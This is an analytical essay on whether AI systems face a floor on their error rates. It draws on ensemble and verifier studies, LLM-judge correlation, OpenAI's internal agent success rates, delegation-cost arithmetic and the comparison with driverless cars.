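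Some of this agreement comes from tempting wrong options, which would mislead people too, but shared errors weaken voting whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

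*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in rough numerical estimates. The random scatter between attempts was independent, so averaging removes it. But each model's average error on a question correlated with other models' errors at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. The paper attributes only a small part of this correlation to mistakes in the answer key. Averaging more attempts therefore moves the group's estimate toward an answer that still contains the shared error.

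*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.77, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The contrast is less striking than it looks because the human figures come from other research, and any forecasters who give an event similar odds will miss by similar amounts when the unlikely outcome occurs.

For a system that has to choose one of its models' answers, the share of questions that every model gets wrong sets a hard limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this share on several tests:

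| | Best single model | At least one model right | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (67 models, 330 questions) | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Hard programming problems (18 models, 63 problems) | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (52 models, 130 questions) | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Graduate science, written answers (79 questions) | 77% | 87.3% | 12.7% |

The multiple-choice result is misleadingly good, since with 52 models and only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer by chance. When Chen removed the options from some of the same questions, there were ten of the 79 that no model answered correctly. These counts are small (17 math questions and five programming problems), and some may be grading errors. An earlier version of Chen's automatic grader misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points.

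The gap between the first two columns is what a perfect method of choosing between answers would gain, and the simple methods fell far short of it. On a mix of easier tests with 15 models, Chen tried four programs that pick a model for each question. The best captured 9% of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from zero. On a harder test, votes by three models scored on average ten points below the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Combining different models did help a little when they were equally good, and three of them then beat three attempts by the best model by about 2.7 points.

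### Checks that a computer can run

A system can succeed much more often if a program can check which answers are right. If a model writes a working program 20% of the time, voting among its attempts would tend to select a wrong one. With an automatic test that identifies working programs, the system succeeds if at least one attempt works. The chance of that (pass@k) is 89% for ten independent attempts and 99% for 20. On Chen's programming problems, perfect tests would let a system use any working answer from the 18 models and solve 92.1% of the problems, compared with 82.5% for the best model. Tests would not help with the five problems that every model failed.

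Real tests are incomplete, so some wrong programs pass. Suppose a test passes 5% of wrong programs and the system retries until something passes. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts then ends up with a correct program 83% of the time. On harder problems, where it succeeds on 1% of attempts, only 17% of the programs that pass are correct. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise that share, because it is limited by the gaps in the test. Developers therefore need much better tests when they rely on retries to solve very hard problems than when they use retries to catch occasional mistakes.

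Mathematical proofs have the strictest checks. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI system writes out every step of a proof, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The best example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies a limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof by working with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean code, with no conventional paper. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls the proof AI-written.

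The code is 17 million lines long. If a model made one uncaught error per million lines on average, a text of that length would have about a one in 24 million chance of being flawless. That calculation doesn't apply here because the Lean kernel checks the finished proof, regardless of how many failed attempts came before it. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

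Someone still has to confirm that a computer-checked proof proves the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not promised that it would. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

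The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Nobody had to read 17 million lines to know what the code proved. A statement can be much harder to check when the library lacks the definitions it needs. According to Xena, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 further lines.

The kernel is software too, so it can have bugs, and AI agents proved very good at finding them in 2026. Lean now includes four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, since two compilers are unlikely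 to have the same bug. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Redundancy works much better here than in a vote between language models, because the developers can deliberately build the checkers differently.

### Models that check themselves and each other

Most work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. No program can confirm that a legal argument is sound or a market forecast is sensible, so developers often ask a model to review the work.

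Models can be poor at noticing their own mistakes as they make them. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four small open models state their confidence at each step of math problems, and isolated 2,017 errors on problems the models were able to solve. At the first error, their average confidence was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more on fewer than 9% of errors in one model and fewer than 1.6% in the others.

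Models corrected their errors 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often when Theron inserted a confidence of 10% at the point of the error than when the inserted confidence was 95%. Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors, not repairing them. This slightly overstates the result, because the models corrected at most 38.5% of the errors even when explicitly told to rethink. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models the correct answers to questions they had missed. The models wrote themselves hints and tried again, but improved by only 4.4%. Both studies used small models, so they are weak evidence about the leading ones.

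Self-correction works better when an answer is easy to verify. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) had models review their answers without outside feedback, and accuracy pooled across models rose on every benchmark. The largest gain was on logical satisfiability problems, which require assigning true or false to each variable so that a formula holds. Review removed about 66% of the errors there, probably because a model can substitute its answer into the formula and see whether it works. Adding a full nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% accuracy, would require removing 90% of errors. On Codenames, a word-association game with no such check, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after reviewing its answers.

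Better models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models fixed their errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. The stronger models' lower rate doesn't mean they were less reliable, because they may have stopped making the easy mistakes, leaving only ones that were harder to spot.

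A second model can check the work without having made the same mistake, but it may miss the same kinds of errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, the three averaged 92% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so by the study's formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), the three judges provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. On 300 comparisons about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below the judges' average of 71%.

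Mistakes in the reference answers may explain part of this correlation, because three accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a pair with the wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that random labeling mistakes made little difference for a set of ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels would have little effect. Weaker models shared fewer errors with the leading ones. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models doubled the independent evidence, but the larger panel's majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three strongest judges.

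Having models debate one another is not an easy way to correct their errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 points, while no debate did as well as its strongest member alone. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies the theory of error-correcting codes to groups of agents. It explains that its favorable results do not extend to debates in general, because its model covers messages that go missing, while a message in a debate can be persuasive and wrong.

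### How good a check has to be

Longer jobs require more reliable checks. Suppose a checker reviews each step taken by the model that errs on 1% of steps, and sends any error it finds back to be redone. To complete 1,000 steps 99% of the time, the checker can miss only one error in 1,000. If it misses 8%, roughly the error rate of the three leading judges, the system succeeds about 45% of the time. Adding a second, independent checker would raise this to 94%, but with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, it would rise to only about 62%. These figures are only illustrative, because choosing the better of two responses is a different task from finding an error in a long piece of work, but they show how much shared blind spots can reduce the benefit of a second checker.

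Correction can therefore remove the ceiling where a model is right at least occasionally and a cheap, accurate check exists. Mathematics with a trusted formal statement meets both conditions. So do many programming tasks with thorough tests, and routine procedures that can be split into small steps with known rules. In these areas, even if the model's own error rate could never fall below some level, this would mostly raise costs, and a forecaster should not treat it as a barrier. Factual work is in between, because web search is a useful but imperfect check. It roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard.

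Correction helps much less on tasks that a model never gets right, and these seem to account for most of the failures in METR's data. It also helps little with work that depends on judgment, such as choosing a research direction, because the reviewing model may make the same mistake as the model that did the work. Models were weakest on this kind of work in METR's November results, so the tasks that most need a good check often lack one. Reliability on these tasks has to come from better models or from people, whose time is expensive. Running whole research programs or companies unattended depends heavily on such work, so the million-step result gives little reason to shorten timelines for AI systems doing so.

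## Records of error from real use, and the cost of checking

When no program can check an agent's work, a person has to, and the checking is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds often enough at the actual jobs people give it. The most detailed public figures on these success rates come from AI companies' research departments. The figures are also directly relevant to AI timelines, because many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will soon do AI research with little supervision.

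### Success rates inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's research staff use coding agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each delegated task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November, with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human help:

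| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied widely by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That probably overstates the failures, because the 75% presumably includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in.

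According to the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Some were presumably rescuing an agent from a bad mistake, which is a sign of unreliability. Others were presumably answering a question that their instructions had left open, as they would for a capable new colleague. A count of interventions doesn't distinguish between the two or show how long they took.

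Agents appear to have become dependable at some jobs. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents produced in August. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

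OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because a system that can do a task may still fail at it most of the time. A forecaster who takes the announcement as evidence of reliability will expect unattended research too soon.

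### What people choose to delegate

OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% could overstate or understate any improvement in the models.

Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well. Monitoring training runs, the work with the 79% success rate, was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. If agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else, an increase in monitoring from 20% to 40% of delegated tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

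But people also hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI found that staff delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still have been vaguer or more difficult than a three-hour task in March, in which case the agents improved more than the figures show. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could give its October agents a sample of the March tasks.

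The classifier also adds some uncertainty. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and a disproportionate share of these may have been open-ended research, where success is hard to judge. A model that grades another model's work can also miss the same errors the other model missed. The doubling on two-to-four-hour tasks is large enough that some real improvement is likely, but the exact rates deserve less trust than METR's, which come from fixed tasks with known scoring.

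### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

On METR's benchmark, the best models reportedly succeed half the time on tasks that take people about a work week, but OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Naam argues that this gap undermines the best-known forecasts of an imminent takeoff, because benchmarks tend to use clear-cut tasks that a program can score, and real work is messier.

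Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate the METR horizon of the models that each company was using. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of rapid automation, were more than 110 times as long as those in either company's data. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

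In a second comparison, Naam divides an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September by the internal horizons at the same two companies and gets ratios of 133 and 177. The internal 80% horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which puts the estimates in the first comparison at six to seven hours. A short horizon is consistent with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and states that humans remain involved even though some components are being automated.

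OpenAI's two October rates allow a rough check on Naam's figure of 12 minutes. If METR's S-shaped curve passes through 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours (the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale), the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure. But a slightly steeper curve that misses each rate by less than three percentage points gives an 80% horizon of 41 minutes. On that curve, the benchmark estimate is about ten times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon, instead of 33 times.

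The same uncertainty affects the claim that the gap is growing:

| Calculated from OpenAI's rates | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon, separate slope for each month | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| 80% horizon, March's slope for both months | 13 minutes | 41 minutes | 3.2-fold |

At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows almost fourfold in seven months. The internal horizons grew more slowly in all three rows, so Naam is probably right that the gap widened. But it widened by a factor of about three in the second row and only 1.2 in the third. The 80% horizon depends most on the rates for tasks of under an hour.

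### Replies to Naam

Naam's post responds to the criticisms that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

The first objection does little to weaken the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam's index-based estimates of six to seven hours fall within the four to eight hours that METR's 40-hour horizon implies at 80% success. The 26.7-hour estimate is well above that range, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are less trustworthy unless the leading model in September was much stronger than the ones METR measured.

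Anthropic being ahead also cannot explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse inside OpenAI than their benchmark scores predict, though it could still mean that research is speeding up faster outside OpenAI. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, probably mostly because of AI assistance, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Neither figure is a success rate, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

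The objection about impossible tasks is much better, because even a few of them greatly shorten the 80% horizon. A researcher might ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, or for a fix to a file that the agent has no permission to open. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, this halves the 80% horizon. With 15% impossible tasks, the horizon shrinks to a quarter, and with 20% it is close to zero however good the agent is.

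Impossible tasks explain much less of the gap at 50% success, where METR's horizon of 40 hours is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. An agent with a true 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete about 93% of two-to-four-hour tasks. About half of those tasks would have to be impossible to bring the rate down to 46%. That is hard to believe, since professional researchers chose to delegate this work.

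A difference in how the two organizations measure human time could explain more of the gap. METR bases its task lengths mostly on the times of people new to the work, who took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff in the contractor experiment by Kwa and colleagues. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, an hour in its data corresponds to many hours on METR's scale, and most of the 18-fold gap could disappear. The difference matters to a company that wants to replace experienced staff, because an agent with a 40-hour horizon on the benchmark may be doing work that those staff finish in an afternoon.

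Naam's argument is therefore a good reason not to equate benchmark hours with hours of a researcher's work. It is weaker evidence that progress is stalling, and no evidence of an error floor, since unassisted success rose in both bands. The 50% horizon calculated from OpenAI's rates doubled about every five months. If that continued, it would reach 40 hours around the middle of 2028, about 21 months after October 2026. A forecaster who had applied METR's week-long horizon to real research would need to delay that milestone by about the same amount.

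### Court filings, voting questions and a survey

Records from public use are less detailed, and many are only lists of incidents. One tracker of court filings had reportedly recorded 1,598 US cases with invented citations by June 2026. A lawyer can catch this error by looking up each citation, so the count is evidence of a lot of careless checking, but it doesn't measure how often models invent citations. The cases would amount to 1.6% of filings prepared with chatbots if lawyers had used them for 100,000 filings, and 0.016% if they had used them for 10 million.

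A case appears in such a tracker only if a model invents a citation, a lawyer files it unchecked, and somebody notices. The count can rise because any of these becomes more common, or because more lawyers use AI. Suppose 10,000 filings involve AI one year, and 2% contain an invented citation that someone catches, for a total of 200 cases. If AI use grows to 200,000 filings the next year and the rate falls to 0.2%, there are 400 new cases, twice as many as the year before, even though the rate has fallen by 90%. A running total is even less useful for judging a trend, because it cannot go down.

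Queen and Zou found that some of the latest models rarely invent citations, so new cases may come largely from people who use older or weaker models and don't check the output. These cases are a problem for courts, but they are a poor guide to what the best systems will be able to do. Complaints about new models, like incident counts, don't show how many tasks users tried, so they can't be turned into a failure rate. For example, Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance*, reported that Google was defending its model, a day after unveiling it, against claims that it struggled in real use despite impressive benchmark scores.

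A test with a fixed set of questions avoids this problem. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

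These rates are high for a subject on which a mistake could keep someone from voting. They are weak evidence that error rates have a floor, because one widely used chatbot made less than a third as many errors as another. Looking up the current rules is also a fairly simple remedy for outdated answers. The 14% applies to the testers' questions, and voters may ask easier or harder ones.

Unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's study of more than 80,000 people. This shows that errors matter to users and could slow adoption. But the answers cannot be used to track the error rate, because people may worry more about errors as they give AI more important work, even if the errors become rarer.

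### When checking saves time

The value of delegating a task to a language model depends on both how often the model makes errors and how long it takes to check whether the result is right.

Suppose a task takes a person h hours, checking an agent's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt is right with probability p. If the attempt is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. The expected time is then c + (1 − p)h, compared with h for doing it without the agent. Delegation saves ph − c hours on average, so it is worthwhile when

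p > c/h

If an agent succeeds at a four-hour task 46% of the time, using it saves an average of about 1.3 hours when checking its work takes half an hour. At the same success rate, a two-hour check leads to an average loss of about ten minutes.

The rule also gives the longest check that still saves time, which is p × h. These are the results for tasks in the middle of OpenAI's two bands:

| | March | October |
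|---|---|---|
| Three-hour task | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Six-hour task | 47 minutes | 126 minutes |

The agents were less reliable on the longer tasks, but delegating those could still save more time, because each success was worth twice as much. This helps explain why people rely so heavily on agents that fail more than half the time. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors make agents useless.

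A very low success rate can be acceptable when a task is hard to do but quick to check. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes Aletheia, a mathematics agent that disproved a decade-old conjecture but was mostly wrong when its developers evaluated it on 700 open problems. If a problem would take a mathematician 400 hours to solve and a proposed solution takes eight hours to check, the agent saves time on average as long as it is right more than 2% of the time. But 700 checks of that length would take 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science for similar reasons.

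The simple rule leaves out several things. Writing instructions takes time, which has to be added to c. A failed attempt may contain useful work, so the person may not need to start over. OpenAI's figures on interventions suggest that people often correct an agent partway through, which can be much quicker than waiting for it to fail. The last two points make delegation more attractive than p > c/h implies.

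### A limit on how much supervised agents can speed up work

When a person has many tasks to delegate and several agents working at once, checking time limits how much gets done. In an eight-hour day, someone can check 16 results at half an hour each. If 46% are right and the person discards the others, the day yields about seven finished tasks. If each would have taken the person four hours, that is about 29 hours of work. The speed-up is ph/c, where p is the share of results that are right, h is the time the person would need to do a task and c is the time needed to check it. Here it is 3.7. With two-hour checks it is 0.9, so the person would do better working alone.

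If the agent were perfect but the person still checked everything, the speed-up would rise only to h/c, which is 8 in this example. Most of the gain from very high reliability comes from being able to check less. This is why reaching levels such as 99% or 99.9% can matter a great deal to a timeline, even though agents are already useful well below 90%.

OpenAI's data may show such a limit. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the November report, points out that use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Checking may be part of the reason, but experiments also need computing power, which agents cannot create, and researchers may be running fewer but better experiments. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main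 bottleneck.

### Errors that get past the check

Checks miss things. Let m be the share of wrong results that a check fails to catch, and L the eventual cost of such an error, in hours of work. The average saving from delegation becomes

ph − c − (1 − p) × m × (L − h)

The last factor is L − h instead of L because a person who misses an error doesn't spend h hours redoing the task. For a four-hour task, the table gives the highest value of L at which delegation still saves time, first with no check and then with a half-hour check that catches 90% of errors.

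| Success rate | No check | Half-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| 90% | 40 hours | about 310 hours |
| 99% | 400 hours | about 3,500 hours |
| 99.9% | 4,000 hours | about 35,000 hours |

At OpenAI's October success rate, a missed error that wastes more than about 29 hours cancels out the time the agent saves, even with a fairly good check. A bug that spoils a small experiment may waste less time than that, but one that corrupts a large training run or sends a team after a false result for a month wastes far more. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time is therefore useful mostly for work where mistakes waste little time or are easy to spot.

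The same arithmetic gives the point at which a person can stop checking. The half-hour check is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × (1 − m) × (L − h) is greater than c. If a missed error wastes 40 hours, the check stops being worthwhile once the agent succeeds about 98.5% of the time. If a missed error wastes 400 hours, the agent has to succeed nearly 99.9% of the time. For each tenfold increase in the hours lost to a mistake, the agent's failure rate must be roughly ten times lower before unattended work makes sense.

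This makes the slow-nines view more precise. Agents can take over low-stakes work long before high-stakes work, and at the current pace METR measures, each further nine of reliability adds about a year to the wait. A cheap automatic checker shortens the wait by reducing both c and m. Better calibration would also help if it let people check only the results an agent rated as uncertain, but recent models have not consistently improved at distinguishing their failures from their successes.

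The damage from an error also depends on how much other work relies on it by the time someone finds it. The sign error in OpenAI's mathematics papers undermined one argument and other work that depended on it, but the damage stayed small because the company withdrew the three affected papers the day after releasing them. It also revised 14 others. If agents had built on the faulty result for several months before anyone checked it, the error could have wasted more effort than the original work saved.

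## The driverless-car comparison and what forecasters conclude

Driverless cars are the best-known case of a machine that had to become extremely reliable before people could stop watching it. They worked in demonstrations decades before they carried paying passengers without a driver, and some people expect AI agents to take similarly long to go from demonstrations to unsupervised work. Others think agents can transform the world while they still fail often.

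### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy made the driverless-car comparison in October 2025, in an interview that Patel published as *AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, from 2017 to 2022.

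Equal work per nine means that errors fall exponentially with effort. If each nine takes w units of work, then after W units

failure rate = 10^(−W/w)

In the march of nines, the failure rate never levels off. If there were an error floor, each nine would take more work than the last until no amount of work produced another. The march of nines predicts a delay and, taken literally, rules out a floor, so it counts against the claim that language models have reached a limit.

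Tesla's two or three nines in five years works out to one every 20 to 30 months. Ord's estimate for AI agents, based on entirely different evidence, was about two years per nine at METR's 2025 pace. At Tesla's pace, an agent that starts at 90% reliability reaches 99.9% in roughly three to five years. In a decade it gains four to six nines, which takes it to at least 99.999%. Few office jobs need reliability close to that, so the need for more nines doesn't by itself imply that useful agents are a decade away.

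Karpathy based his ten-year estimate for agents mainly on abilities they lacked at the time, such as learning on the job and operating a computer well. When Patel asked why it would take ten years instead of one or 50, Karpathy cited his intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, which his experience at Tesla had reinforced. A forecaster who thinks agents have since gained the missing abilities can therefore accept the march of nines and still reject the ten-year estimate.

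Even if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it may not take the same amount of time. A team that doubled its effort every year might gain one nine in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. But if errors fall as a power law in computing power, each nine takes a fixed multiple of the computing power needed for the one before. The nines then arrive at a steady pace only while computing power grows exponentially, and they arrive more slowly if that growth slows.

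### From a perfect drive to a paid service

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy took a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early version of Waymo, Google's driverless car, and thought the technology was very close to ready. About six years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened paid rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix.

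Waymo had about 4,000 cars by October 2026, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 and counts 15 US metropolitan areas with a robotaxi service.

The march of nines fits this history reasonably well. Patel's figure for human drivers is one mistake every 400,000 miles, presumably meaning one bad enough to cause a crash. For four-mile rides, that is one mistake in 100,000 rides, or five nines. A car that completed 90% of its rides would need four more nines, which would take seven to ten years at Tesla's pace. Waymo took six years to open in one city and 12 to reach its present size. This is only a rough check, since nobody knows how many nines the 2014 car had, and the two companies built very different systems. The count also depends on the unit, since the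 same standard measured per mile is between five and six nines.

The safety record since then shows no sign of a floor on the error rate, though most of the public evidence comes from the company. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter and says new company figures show that Waymo's advantage, presumably over human drivers, is not shrinking as the company grows. At Patel's rate, people would make about 125 mistakes over that distance. New cities expose the cars to unfamiliar roads, weather and habits, so a system that could handle only situations it had already encountered should have become less safe as it spread.

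Karpathy said in 2025 that self-driving was nowhere near finished because there were very few cars, they lost money, and remote staff still helped them. The point about few cars is becoming outdated. DiMauro reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Growing fivefold in 14 months means doubling about every six months.

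The other two points have held up better. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but it now drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Stumpf notes that expansion also requires more remote operators, though Karpathy admitted he was guessing about how much these operators do. Still, a forecaster who expects the delay to end once the last nine of reliability is reached will be too early, because a reliable service can still be too expensive to spread quickly.

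### Rare situations and expensive mistakes

The comparison with driverless cars works best where a single failure can do great harm. Karpathy said this applies to much production software, because one mistake can create a security hole that exposes the personal data of millions of people. Someone writing a small program for fun doesn't face that risk and can use an agent with one nine of reliability (90%).

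Unlike a person, an agent can also run as many copies at once. Suppose an agent makes one disastrous mistake in every seven years of work, which would be a good record for an employee. A company running 1,000 copies at human speed would have a disaster about every two and a half days. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time, as could driverless cars running the same software.

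Patel objected that much of the decade in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have. Moving an AI system into a new kind of work might then be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not convinced that models provide so much without further work. The results of Humanity's First Exam partly support both views. Most wrong answers came from misread images, so perception is still a weakness, but the best models got nearly every question right, which suggests that new projects no longer have to build perception from nothing.

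### What software can do that a car can't

A coding agent can run its program, read the error message, discard the work and start over before anyone uses the result, but a car can't undo a misjudged left turn. Developers can also release agents first for jobs where mistakes do little harm, and make them more reliable while earning money from them. Waymo had to make its cars safe enough for public roads before it could offer even one paid ride without a driver.

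Some of the later delays should also be shorter for software, because another copy of a model needs computing power but no new vehicle. Karpathy granted this, calling bits "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and expected faster adoption as a result.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify as on METR's tasks. Redwood had expected a factor of only about four. A twentyfold increase is 4.3 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at METR's current pace, which is longer than it takes to gain an extra nine of reliability. The gap gives an idea of how much checking helps, but the easy-to-verify tasks may also have clearer goals, so checking probably doesn't account for all of it.

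The same post estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The gap calculated from OpenAI's October success rates was about 18-fold. By either figure, agents do far better when they get automatic feedback on their failures, and a driverless car rarely gets such feedback before the damage is done.

### Reliability as a reason for longer timelines

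Some AI researchers have longer timelines partly because of their experience with unreliable tools. A script that works 90% of the time seems fine when someone runs it by hand a few times, but in a chain of such scripts something often breaks, and somebody has to find and repair it. Effort rises most when a process goes from never needing a person to sometimes needing one, because someone then has to be available at all times. On this view, impressive demonstrations make AI look further along than it is, because models can do far more advanced tasks at 90% reliability than at 99.9%.

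The driverless-car comparison is a good argument for a lag between demonstrations and dependable products, and METR's data support one. But the lag lengthens a forecaster's timeline only if the forecaster had been treating demonstrations as finished products. Dependable work also doesn't seem to be falling further behind, since METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates. The lag matters less for tools that flag their own failures, because a person only has to handle the flagged jobs.

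The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that the problem is structural because language models predict text without an explicit model of the facts, and that dependable AI will need hybrid systems that also reason with symbols. Even if this is right, the delay depends on how different the hybrid has to be from current systems. A language model that writes proofs for Lean's kernel to check is already a sort of hybrid, and building it didn't require a new kind of language model. Marcus's argument is stronger for work where nobody knows how to write the symbolic part.

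Cotra, by contrast, wrote in March 2026 that a forecast made less than two months earlier, of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, already looked much too conservative. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours on METR's kind of software task. If the work week reported in November is the 50% horizon, the 24-hour forecast was too low and the 100-hour guess may turn out too high.

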